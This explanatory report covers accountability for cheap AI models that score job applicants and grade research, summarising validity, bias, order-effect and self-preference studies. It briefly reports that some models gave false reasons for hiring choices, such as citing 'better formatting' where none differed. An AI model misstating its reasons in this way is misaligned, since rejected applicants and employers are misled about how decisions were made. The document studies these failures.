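# Accountability when cheap AI models score, rank and credit people in bulk

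## What does it mean for a cheap model to judge people in bulk?

Employers, research funders, universities and governments use artificial intelligence models to judge people and institutions thousands at a time, by scoring job applications, sorting grants, classifying research and assigning credit for it. Hiring is the most familiar case. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) cites reports that 45% of companies in the United States and 43% in Japan have adopted AI tools for hiring. Organisations often use small or inexpensive models for this work because each judgment is short and there are so many to make. Unlike an error in a single judgment, a consistent bias in the model affects everyone the organisation uses it to judge. Several companies and people share responsibility for the results.

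An employer might receive 2,000 applications for one vacancy. Software extracts the text of each CV and puts it into a prompt, the written instruction to the model, along with the job description and perhaps a list of criteria. The model returns a score, for example from 0 to 10. The employer then selects applicants by threshold (everyone who scores 7 or more) or by rank (the top 100). If the employer takes the top 100, a recruiter reads those CVs and nobody reads the other 1,900. The recruiter can therefore catch the model's mistake when a weak applicant gets through, but not when a strong applicant is rejected.

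### From one output to a list

A model in such a pipeline can give its judgement in a single word. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave fourteen language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, a job posting and a candidate's profile, and required a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. Other designs add up several outputs for each person. Roy (2026), in *CreateScore*, scored data science CVs out of 30, with ten points for five years of relevant experience and five for each of four other criteria (Python and SQL, cloud platforms, research experience, and advanced statistical methods). For each criterion, the model decided whether the CV stated it, implied it or lacked it.

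Models score, rank and attribute credit. Scoring means judging each item by itself. Ranking means either sorting those scores or prompting the model to compare candidates directly. Attributing credit means deciding which of several people with the same name wrote a paper, which university the paper counts for, or which team member did which part of a project.

An aggregate judgment is a decision, count, average or ranking that someone builds from many single outputs. Examples are the shortlist of 100 and a league table of universities based on a hundred thousand labels for individual papers. Aggregation introduces choices that no single output contains. With a rank cut-off, whether an applicant who scored 7 advances depends on how many others scored 8, so an applicant can lose a place because of an error in someone else's score. Errors too small to matter in one label can also change a total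 if they add up rather than cancel out.

### What makes a model small, and why organisations choose one

A small model is one well below the current best in ability, which an organisation picks for cost, speed or data privacy. On the 2026 Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Two current budget models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember, both score 36 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category of knowledge and reasoning. It includes no test of judging people, so the 29-point gap measures general ability and gives no error rate for screening CVs.

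Small models include budget versions of commercial models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The size of an open-weight model is public, and the small ones have roughly 1 to 35 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* uses size classes close to that range: "tiny" up to 4 billion, "small" from 4 to 40 billion, and "large" above 150 billion. Older models that once led the field also count as small if an organisation still runs them at the end of 2026.

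Narrow classifiers are a different technology from language models. A developer trains one on labelled examples to answer one fixed question, often from the keywords in a document. Xu and colleagues point out that such a program may fail to recognise "software developer" and "software engineer" as the same role, which a language model handles easily. A prompt in plain words sets a language model's task, so whoever writes the prompt can change the task by changing a sentence. Findings about one technology do not carry over to the other without fresh evidence.

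Price is the obvious reason to choose a small model. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40, which is 80 times as much. If each of the 2,000 applications takes 3,000 tokens of input, for the CV, the job description and the instructions, and 200 tokens of output, the job uses 6 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens.

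| | Claude Haiku 5.5 (budget) | Claude Fable 5.2 (top) |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 6 million tokens | $0.60 | $48 |
| Output, 0.4 million tokens | $0.20 | $16 |
| Total for 2,000 applications | $0.80 | $64 |
| Total if the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per application | $2.80 | $224 |
| Intelligence Index score | 36 | 65 |

Haiku's price halves again if the employer can wait for batch processing. The price also depends on how much the model reasons. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, sent the model the same drawing request at several effort settings and paid under a tenth of a cent at the lowest and 3.4 cents at the highest.

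For one vacancy, though, the saving is only about $63, or $221 with the longer reasoning, which is little justification for using a much weaker model on 2,000 people. The saving is much larger for a company that sells screening to many employers. On the same assumptions, ten million applications a year cost $4,000 with the budget model and $320,000 with the top one.

Small models can also be faster. Xu and colleagues ran two open-weight models of 8 billion parameters on a single graphics card. With example résumés in the prompt, Qwen3-8B took 3.8 seconds per résumé and Llama-3.1-8B took 2.1. Two budget commercial models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, took 5.1 and 7.5 seconds. At those rates, Qwen gets through 2,000 résumés in a little over two hours and GPT-5-nano in a little over four. An employer can send many requests to a commercial service at once, so the difference may not matter.

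Privacy is a stronger reason. CVs contain names, work histories and sometimes statements of personal values, and Xu and colleagues chose open-weight models so that a company could keep all of this data on its own machines. Anthropic by default retains data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can arrange to have none retained. A company that keeps the data in-house gives up some capability. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis put the strongest open-weight model 12 points behind the strongest closed model.

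Some systems use a small model for easy decisions and a larger one for uncertain ones. In Roy's system, the small model had 8 billion parameters and the larger one had 120 billion. This cut token use by 65% compared with sending everything to the larger model. But the small model disagreed with the larger one on 19.4% of the decisions it kept and 16.2% of those it passed on, so choosing which cases to pass on at random would have worked at least as well. The test covered only 61 synthetic CVs and one job description.

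Budget models with equal overall scores can also fail in different ways. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that Muse Ember answered 21% of questions correctly and Haiku 5.5 answered 35%. Muse Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions, and when it did not know the answer, it guessed wrongly about half as often as Haiku. When a model declines, a person can see the gap and fill it, but a model cannot decline if the prompt accepts only yes or no.

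### How to tell whether a score is right

Checking a model's output requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case. It exists for some tasks, such as checking whether a paper lists a given university among its authors' affiliations. In hiring it mostly does not exist, since nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers then use a substitute, and the choice of substitute can change the result more than the choice of model does. Xu and colleagues had no recruiters' verdicts for their 1,655 Japanese résumés, so they treated the verdicts of three stronger models, one model at a time, as the correct answers. The three models were not unanimous on 39% of the résumés. With no examples in its prompt, Qwen3-8B gave one set of answers, which was 61% accurate measured against one model's verdicts, 67% against another's and 86% against the third's.

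Where ground truth exists, three numbers describe a yes-or-no judgment. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 applicants are suitable. The base rate, the true share of cases with the property, is then 10%. If the model passes 160 of those 200, its sensitivity, the share of suitable people that it finds, is 80%. If it also passes 180 of the 1,800 unsuitable applicants, its false positive rate is 10%. Both rates sound respectable, but fewer than half of the 340 CVs the recruiter receives come from suitable people, because the base rate is so low that the unsuitable applicants who pass outnumber the suitable ones. Those CVs also don't include the 40 suitable applicants whom the model missed.

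Errors can also be random or systematic. Random error varies from case to case, and averaging many judgments reduces it. For example, a model might give the same CV a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, but the mean of twenty runs would be close to 7. Systematic error shifts scores for a given kind of case in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Roy's 8-billion-parameter model, working alone, scored CVs an average of 1.80 points higher than the larger model did on the 30-point scale. If every CV gained 1.80 points, the applicants' order would stay the same, but more of them would clear a fixed threshold. If only some CVs gained points, such as those with a career break, the order could change too. Roy cautions that the larger model's scores are not ground truth either, so the 1.80-point difference could reflect errors in both models.

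Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, from -1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. If a model and an expert order five applicants identically except that they swap the first two, the usual formula (Spearman's) gives 0.9, which is high. But if the employer interviews only one person, the swap determines who that is. A single correlation for a whole list is a poor measure of agreement near the cut-off, where small differences in rank can change who is selected.

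A bad outcome can come from the prompt, the input or the cut-off as well as from the size of the model, and replacing a small model with a large one doesn't fix those other faults. Adding three sample résumés to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 61% to 67% in Xu and colleagues' study, by the strictest of its three standards, though they chose that setup as the best of many they tried. The input can be faulty before it reaches the model. Text extraction can scramble real CVs that are scanned or set in several columns, a problem Roy's synthetic CVs avoided. Xu and colleagues deleted every résumé entry of 100 characters or fewer as irrelevant to quality. That was reasonable for their data, but in a live system the same rule would erase a short, good answer. Even perfectly accurate scores will exclude good applicants if the employer sets the cut-off too high.

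### Who has to answer for the result

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out. Under this definition, an actor owes an account to a forum, which may be a person, an organisation or the general public. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that being harmed by blameworthy action is almost always enough to give a person a place in the forum and the power to demand an explanation.

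Accountability for bulk scoring consists of four duties. An identifiable person or organisation must take responsibility for the result, explain how it was produced, enable others to check that explanation against records and tests, and correct mistakes. The duty to correct goes further than the consequences for the actor that Bovens describes, because fining an employer does not give a wrongly rejected applicant an interview.

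Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that writers often confuse accountability with transparency or legal liability. An employer that publishes its prompt but has nobody who can reopen a rejection is transparent but not accountable. Chaturvedi and colleagues also treat setting a threshold as an accountability decision that needs a recorded justification. Their example is the threshold for flagging unsupported statements in a model's output, but the argument applies at least as well to the score below which no human reads a CV.

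Six parties take part in a typical pipeline:

- The model developer trains the underlying model and decides when to update or withdraw it.
- The vendor builds the scoring tool around that model, often including the prompt and the text extraction, and sells it.
- The deployer, here the employer, uses the tool to decide about people and usually sets the criteria and the cut-off.
- The human reviewer reads what survives the cut and may have the authority to overrule a score.
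- The auditor tests the system from outside the team that runs it, for instance with a bias audit, which checks whether the tool selects groups at different rates and need not test whether the scores are correct.
- The person judged has the most at stake and usually the least information. Contestation is this person's ability to learn of the decision, see its basis, dispute it and have it changed.

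One company may fill several of these roles, for example when an employer downloads an open-weight model and writes its own prompt. When different companies fill them, each can give only part of the explanation. *Computer Says No* (2021) draws on an earlier review by Wieringa, which describes algorithmic accountability as a network of actors who each have to explain and justify what they did. How the law divides those duties between vendor and employer is a separate question.

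Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that developers update models after release and deployers change prompts, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Anthropic commits to keeping Haiku 5.5 available until at least 7 October 2027. If an applicant disputes a score after the model is withdrawn, the employer may be unable to rerun the test, and the explanation will depend on whatever records it kept. A deployer that runs an open-weight model can store the exact version alongside the prompt, which gives small in-house models a clear advantage when someone asks the deployer to explain a score.

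## How accurately do language models judge job applicants?

An employer that can reproduce a score still needs evidence that the score was right. It needs to know whether the model picks the better-qualified applicant (validity) and whether it treats equally qualified applicants differently because of something irrelevant, such as a name (bias). Many studies measure only bias, but a model that gave every applicant 7 out of 10 would show no bias and still be useless for choosing whom to interview.

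### Picking the better candidate

Nobody knows the true ranking of a real pile of applications, so Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built CVs whose ranking they knew in advance. They collected 186 job advertisements and used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications in each. They generated a base CV that met exactly the requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker CV or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. One applicant in each pair therefore had every qualification the other had, plus at least one more. Nine models compared the pairs, and each could pick either applicant or decline to choose. A model that picked an applicant at random every time would be right half the time.

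The researchers also created equally qualified CVs by rewording the base CV and adding names, awards or memberships that signalled race and gender. The correct answer in these cases was to decline to choose between them.

| Model | Kind | Better applicant picked, one qualification apart | Better applicant picked, three apart | Ties recognised (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | small, open-weight | 66% | 77% | 18% |
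| Gemma 3 12B | small, open-weight | 78% | 98% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | budget, commercial | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | budget, commercial | 79% | 97% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | larger, open-weight | 47% | 82% | 96% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | large, open-weight | 70% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | leading model of 2025 | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | leading model of 2025 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | leading model of 2025 | 90% | 99% | 95% |

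When applicants differed by one qualification, the smallest model picked the better-qualified applicant about two times in three, and even Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so one time in ten. Most models did well once the gap reached three qualifications. Small gaps matter most in practice, because many applicants for a competitive job have similar qualifications.

The leading models did best, but size alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Gemma, with 12 billion parameters, picked the better applicant more often than Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Gemma did much worse on ties, choosing a winner 63% of the time when neither applicant was better. Llama 3.1 8B did so 82% of the time. Castleman and colleagues read some of the models' reasons for these choices and found false ones, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs had similar formatting. An employer that passed on such a reason would mislead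 the rejected applicant.

The kind of error also matters. Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker applicant in 65% of its failures on unequal pairs. For the median model that figure was 7%, and the other failures were refusals to choose. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest score in the table for close pairs, but 94% of its errors were refusals. An employer could pass those cases to a recruiter, though many hiring systems do not let the model decline. Refusals also raise the model's score on ties, since a model that always declined would be credited with recognising every one.

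Synthetic CVs probably make the task too easy. The models picked the better applicant 9 percentage points less often, on average, when judging anonymised CVs that real people had posted to Reddit. For software engineering jobs, Gemma's accuracy fell from 96% to 81% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97% to 92%, averaged over all three sizes of gap. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current budget models such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

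The answer format also affects how well a model's judgments track an applicant's qualifications. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India to four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. They asked for a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, or a score out of 100, and checked whether the answer moved in the right direction when they added or removed three qualifications. Scores out of 100 did so most often and yes-or-no answers least often. For one software job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the base CV an average score of 72.0. Without three of the required qualifications, the CV scored 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time when asked only to shortlist or reject.

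The same score out of 100 means different things from different models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb looked for the score that best separated each model's own acceptances from its rejections, and this score ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer that switches models but keeps its cut-off at 70 unintentionally changes its standard.

Another option is to have the model check each qualification separately, which leaves a record that an applicant could dispute item by item. All four models reliably noticed when the researchers added a qualification, but were much less reliable at noticing when the researchers removed a required one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

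### Tools that cannot do the job at all

A much easier test is whether a tool can detect that an applicant comes from the wrong profession. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, ran this test on 13 "fast" and "slow" models available through the free versions of eight consumer AI services. He submitted three fictitious CVs, from a finance manager, a human resources manager and a call-centre manager in banking, for matching and non-matching jobs. For a human resources vacancy, ChatGPT's fast model gave the human resources CV 83 out of 100, the call-centre CV 61 and the finance CV 24. Grok's fast model gave them 92, 92 and 89, in the same order.

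Webster then applied for a finance director's job with the CV of a waiter and barista. A second version was full of financial jargon in absurd contexts, such as overhearing customers discuss working capital. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both CVs very low scores. For Grok's fast model and the slow model of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, the jargon accounted for nearly all the variation in scores. Slower models spend more computing time on each answer, but Le Chat's result shows that they are not always better judges.

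Grok's fast model had also looked unbiased when Webster changed the applicants' names, and it gave nearly the same score each time he resubmitted a CV. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality", because a model that barely distinguishes between applicants has little opportunity to discriminate. Its consistency doesn't show that its scores were accurate either, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Gemini's slow model was less consistent. Its scores for one unchanged CV had a standard deviation of almost 30% of their average.

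The study is small, with one author, a handful of CVs and few repetitions. Webster also used a ChatGPT model to confirm how well qualified the applicants were, which may have favoured ChatGPT in the results. But a score of 89 for a finance specialist in a human resources job is such a large error that the basic finding does not depend on these details. An employer should check that a tool can distinguish strong applicants from weak ones before relying on a test that found no bias.

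### Small changes to a CV

A model can be accurate on average and still judge an applicant differently when only the presentation changes. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote applicant profiles at set levels of competence, then varied the wording, structure, polish and text extraction quality of each. They used an automatic check to discard any version that altered the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity of the open-weight models they tried, at 0.781, but it reversed 29.6% of its decisions between two applicants when only the presentation changed. Castleman and colleagues found a similar validity for the same model. Mistral-7B had a validity of 0.644 and reversed 41.4% of its decisions.

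Many systems rank CVs before a chat model reads any of them, often using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so software can rank the CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job advertisement. This takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write anything.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial embedding models on synthetic and real CVs. They took the five CVs that ranked highest for a job and changed the name on each to suggest a different gender or race. On average, nearly 46% of those CVs dropped out of the top five. With a longer shortlist of 100, every model still dropped more than 12%.

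Much of the movement in the rankings that looks like severe discrimination may be instability rather than a preference for any group. Seshadri and colleagues also made changes that had nothing to do with identity. They replaced ten characters with those on neighbouring keys, or replaced line breaks with spaces. Some of these changes disturbed the rankings about as much as the new names did. The rejected applicant loses the place either way, but averaging the scores of several versions of a CV would help only with the instability.

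### The same applicant with a different name

Researchers usually isolate bias with a correspondence experiment. They copy an application, change only the name or another sign of race or gender, and compare the outcomes over many pairs. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference must come from that change. Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is modelled on a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

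The best-known early result for language models comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested three embedding models built on the small model Mistral-7B. The study attached 120 names to more than 500 real CVs and ranked them against more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%. Each case is a statistical test of one model in one occupation, so 85.1% corresponds to 23 of 27 tests. That percentage measures how widespread the preference was across models and occupations, not its size.

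Studies of chat models mostly found small gaps, often in favor of women and non-White applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and a transcript of a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. Eight chat models, including small ones such as Mistral 7B and budget ones such as Claude 3 Haiku, rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women somewhat higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 still showed this pattern when the researchers reworded the prompt, told it to follow anti-discrimination guidance or moved the job to a mostly White district.

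*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used a much larger sample, with 24,024 pairs of profiles per model that differed only in whether the name was Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved profiles with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no clear gap. The largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, came from the small Llama-3.1-8B. The largest gender gap came from Claude 3 Haiku, a budget model, which favoured women by 5.80 points.

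These averages don't show how often a name changed the answer for an individual. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 15% of pairs, five times its average gap, because most of the differences cancelled out. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did so in under 4%. GPT-oss-120b had no significant racial gap, but it accepted only 13% of profiles. In about three-fifths of the pairs where it accepted anyone, it accepted only one of the two applicants, although their qualifications were the same. This model would pass a bias test, but an applicant it rejected would still have good reason to complain.

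Roy, Majumdar and Deb found no overall difference in scores between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames. But GPT-OSS-120B scored the same software CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such examples after seeing the results, and some favoured the disadvantaged group, so they are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias.

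### Why studies of bias disagree

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models and most later studies tested chat models, but this difference may not fully explain the conflict, because embedding models also disagree with one another. Seshadri and colleagues found that, among the top tenth of CVs, White women did best 48% of the time with a model from the company Cohere, while White men did best 73% of the time with one from Mistral.

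Wilson and Caliskan's result also depended on how they chose the names. Some names appear far more often than others in the text that models learn from, so the researchers had to decide how to match Black and White names by frequency. They report that a different matching method could change which group the models favoured in most tests. Shortening the CVs, so that the name made up more of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. The study is good evidence that a name can affect an embedding model's ranking, but weak evidence about which group such models generally favour.

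*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests the age of the model as an explanation, since newer training methods may have removed an old preference for White names and then overcorrected. But only one of its models, GPT-3.5, dates from 2023. GPT-3.5 favoured White and male applicants for entry-level jobs in this study, but favoured women and minorities for teaching jobs in the study by Gaebler and colleagues. Age alone cannot explain this reversal within the same family of models.

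Overcorrection during training may still be part of the reason models rate women and minorities higher. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, which summarizes a later version of the Gaebler study covering 11 models, suggests it as a possible cause. Castleman and colleagues suspect the same, because models forced to choose between equally qualified applicants picked White men least often. The guess is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after the relevant training, which none of these studies did.

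There is better evidence that a model's gender bias depends on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary, playing either a regular recruiter or a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. When GPT-4o-mini played the recruiter, its average estimate was $899 higher for the male version. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the same model favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points. A model may favour women when choosing whom to interview but still estimate higher salaries for men.

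Part of that salary gap came from wording, because the male versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive" and the female ones with words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models in the regular recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior expert role. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Studies that change only a name therefore measure something different from studies that change the whole self-description.

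The average gender bias a study finds also depends on which jobs it tests. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 70 occupations and found that models picked women more often in occupations where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. Webster found a correlation of 0.49 between how female a job seemed and how much the models favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that gendered language in the job advertisement may also influence which gender the models favour.

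Model size explains little of the variation in bias. The small Llama had a much larger racial gap than the large one, but the very large Qwen3.5-397B had a gap of 1.04 points and the budget model GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap. Rozado found no sign that larger models were less biased. The direction of bias seems to depend on the combination of model, prompt, output and job, so an employer cannot rely on a published study of the same model to show that its own system is fair.

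When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the real teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Models could still infer gender and race from the rest of the application with considerable accuracy. This also limits what the correspondence experiment can detect, because a system that deletes names will pass any test that changes only names, even if it penalises a group through hobbies, phrasing or career history.

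### The order of the candidates

When a model compares applicants directly, the order in which it sees them can affect its choice, an error that scoring each applicant separately avoids. Rozado showed 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated the request with the names swapped. Over about 30,000 decisions, the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time, so position affected their choices more than gender did.

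Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so order may have mattered only because the candidates were nearly tied. Roy, Majumdar and Deb used pairs in which one CV was better, and order still had a large effect, but in the opposite direction. All four of their models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest CV did best when it came last.

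Since the direction of the order effect varies, an employer cannot correct for it by always putting candidates in a certain order. It can either run every comparison in both orders and treat a change of answer as a tie, which doubles the cost, or score each CV separately. When the models in Rozado's study scored CVs separately, the gender gap shrank to a negligible level, under a tenth of a standard deviation. This result and the finding that scores out of 100 respond best to qualifications favour separate scoring on a fine scale, provided the employer sets a new cut-off for each model and job.

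### Models that favour their own writing

Many applicants now write their CVs with the help of a language model, and the employer may use the same model to judge them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether applicants gain an advantage when the models match. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common and had each of nine models write a new opening summary from the rest of the CV. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger.

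Most models picked their own text. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, the researchers found a self-preference of 82% for GPT-4o and at least 67% for the other large models. This percentage is the chance that a model picks its own text minus the chance that it picks the other, so 82% means that GPT-4o picked its own about 91% of the time. The small models were fairer on this measure, with a self-preference of 28% for Mistral-7B, 11.6% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and none for a Llama model with 1 billion.

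To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu, Li and Jiang had three of the large models each choose four of ten candidates to interview. Five candidates had summaries written by people, and five had summaries written by the model itself. Across 24 occupations, candidates with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

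"Self-preference" may be too strong a term. When a model compared its own summary with one from another model, the preference was much weaker and sometimes reversed. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's writing to its own. The models may mostly favour polished machine prose, whichever model wrote it. In that case, applicants who used any good model would have an advantage over those who wrote their own CVs. The models also saw only the summaries, which averaged about 70 words in the human versions, so the effect on a complete CV could be considerably smaller.

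The researchers tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text.

| Evaluating model | Self-preference before | With the instruction | With a vote of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction costs almost nothing, but it worked well for only one of the three models. The second remedy took a majority vote between the main model and the two smallest Llama models. This reduced the bias more, but two models voting at random would also halve any preference of the main model, including a correct preference for a stronger applicant. For GPT-4o, random votes alone would cut the figure from 82% to 41%, most of the way to the 30% that the researchers measured. Both summaries in each pair described the same person, so the experiment could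 not show whether the panel could still pick out a better candidate. An employer should test that before adopting the vote.

### What laboratory CVs cannot show about products

Nearly all of these researchers sent their own prompts directly to a general-purpose model, and Webster used consumer chatbots. None tested a hiring product sold to employers. Such a product adds its own text extraction, prompt, criteria and cut-off, and sometimes a model its vendor trained for hiring. These additions could make the results better or worse. Webster cites a 2025 comparison by Anzenberg and colleagues in which a proprietary hiring model was more accurate than general-purpose models and selected applicants from different demographic groups at nearly equal rates. An employer buying a product needs results for that product with the settings the employer will use.

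The validity tests also simplify the judgment. In Castleman and colleagues' pairs, the better applicant had every relevant qualification the other had, and more. Choosing between real applicants usually involves trade-offs, such as more experience against a more relevant degree, and competent recruiters may disagree about them. None of the studies checked how applicants performed in the job. Validity here means how well a model matches a CV to an advertisement, so a model with perfect validity would still choose the wrong people if the advertisement asked for the wrong things.

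Data from real use would fill some of these gaps, and the bias audits that some laws require compare how often a tool selects real applicants from each group. Unlike the applicants in a correspondence experiment, however, these groups may differ in their qualifications. The result also depends on the cut-off. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the original teaching applications. On the same ratings, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a 5 counted as success, White applicants did better if a 4 was enough, and the groups were nearly equal if a 3 was enough. The sample was too small to measure these differences precisely.

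## Can small models rank research and give credit to the right people?

A model's scores should be easier to check in research than in hiring, because panels of experts have already graded a very large number of papers. The biggest such exercise is the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the United Kingdom's periodic assessment of university research, and most tests of small models in this area use it. But the organisers destroyed the grades of individual papers, so researchers have had to compare models' scores with department averages or with grades they assigned themselves.

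### How the REF grades research

Universities submitted 185,594 outputs, mainly journal articles, by 76,132 academic staff to the last round, REF 2021, according to *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022). Two experts from the relevant field scored each output separately, then agreed on a grade. They judged originality, significance and rigour, and in some fields they could also look at citation counts, which played a minor part. The grades were 1* (nationally recognised), 2* (internationally recognised), 3* (internationally excellent) and 4* (world leading).

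The results guide how around £2 billion of public money is distributed each year, according to the guidance for the next round (REF 2029, 2025). Universities must submit by 24 November 2028 and will get their results in December 2029, with no right of appeal. Outputs will count for 55% of the overall result, case studies of the research's wider impact for 25%, and statements about strategy and the research environment for 20%.

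REF 2021 published only the percentage of each department's work at each grade. Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher (2025), in *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, quote the organisers as saying that they destroyed the individual grades because these were personal data and should not be kept for longer than necessary. Deletion prevents a 2* from being held against an academic for the rest of their career. It also means that authors can never find out how the experts graded their papers, and that nobody can directly check whether a model would have graded them the same way.

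### Testing small models against expert grades

*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of model sizes. The researchers took 500 articles from each of six health and life science fields in REF 2021, which left 2,780 after they removed duplicates. They gave thirteen models the REF's instructions to its experts, along with the title and abstract of one article at a time. The open-weight models ranged from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 versions with 32 billion, plus the larger Llama 4 Scout. The commercial models were ChatGPT 4o and two budget models, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model scored each article five times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

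They used two substitutes for the missing grades. One was the department's average. If 90% of a department's work got 4* and 10% got 3*, every article from that department counted as 3.9. These averages come from experts' grades, but a model gets no credit for telling a department's best articles from its worst, which lowers the measured correlation. Using averages could also reward a model for favouring the house style of strong departments.

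For the other standard, Thelwall graded all 2,780 articles himself before the tests. These grades are for individual articles, but they come from one information scientist who is not an expert in any of the six fields. A non-specialist may also respond to some of the same surface signs of quality as a language model, which would raise the correlation.

The table gives rank correlations for the best single setup in each field and for a plain average of all 23 setups. All thirteen models ran without example articles in the prompt, and ten of them also ran with examples.

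| Field | Best setup, against Thelwall's grades | Average of all setups, against Thelwall's grades | Best setup, against department averages | Average of all setups, against department averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Public health and primary care | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Allied health, dentistry, nursing, pharmacy | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
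| Psychology, psychiatry, neuroscience | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Biological sciences | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Agriculture, food, veterinary science | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| All six | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

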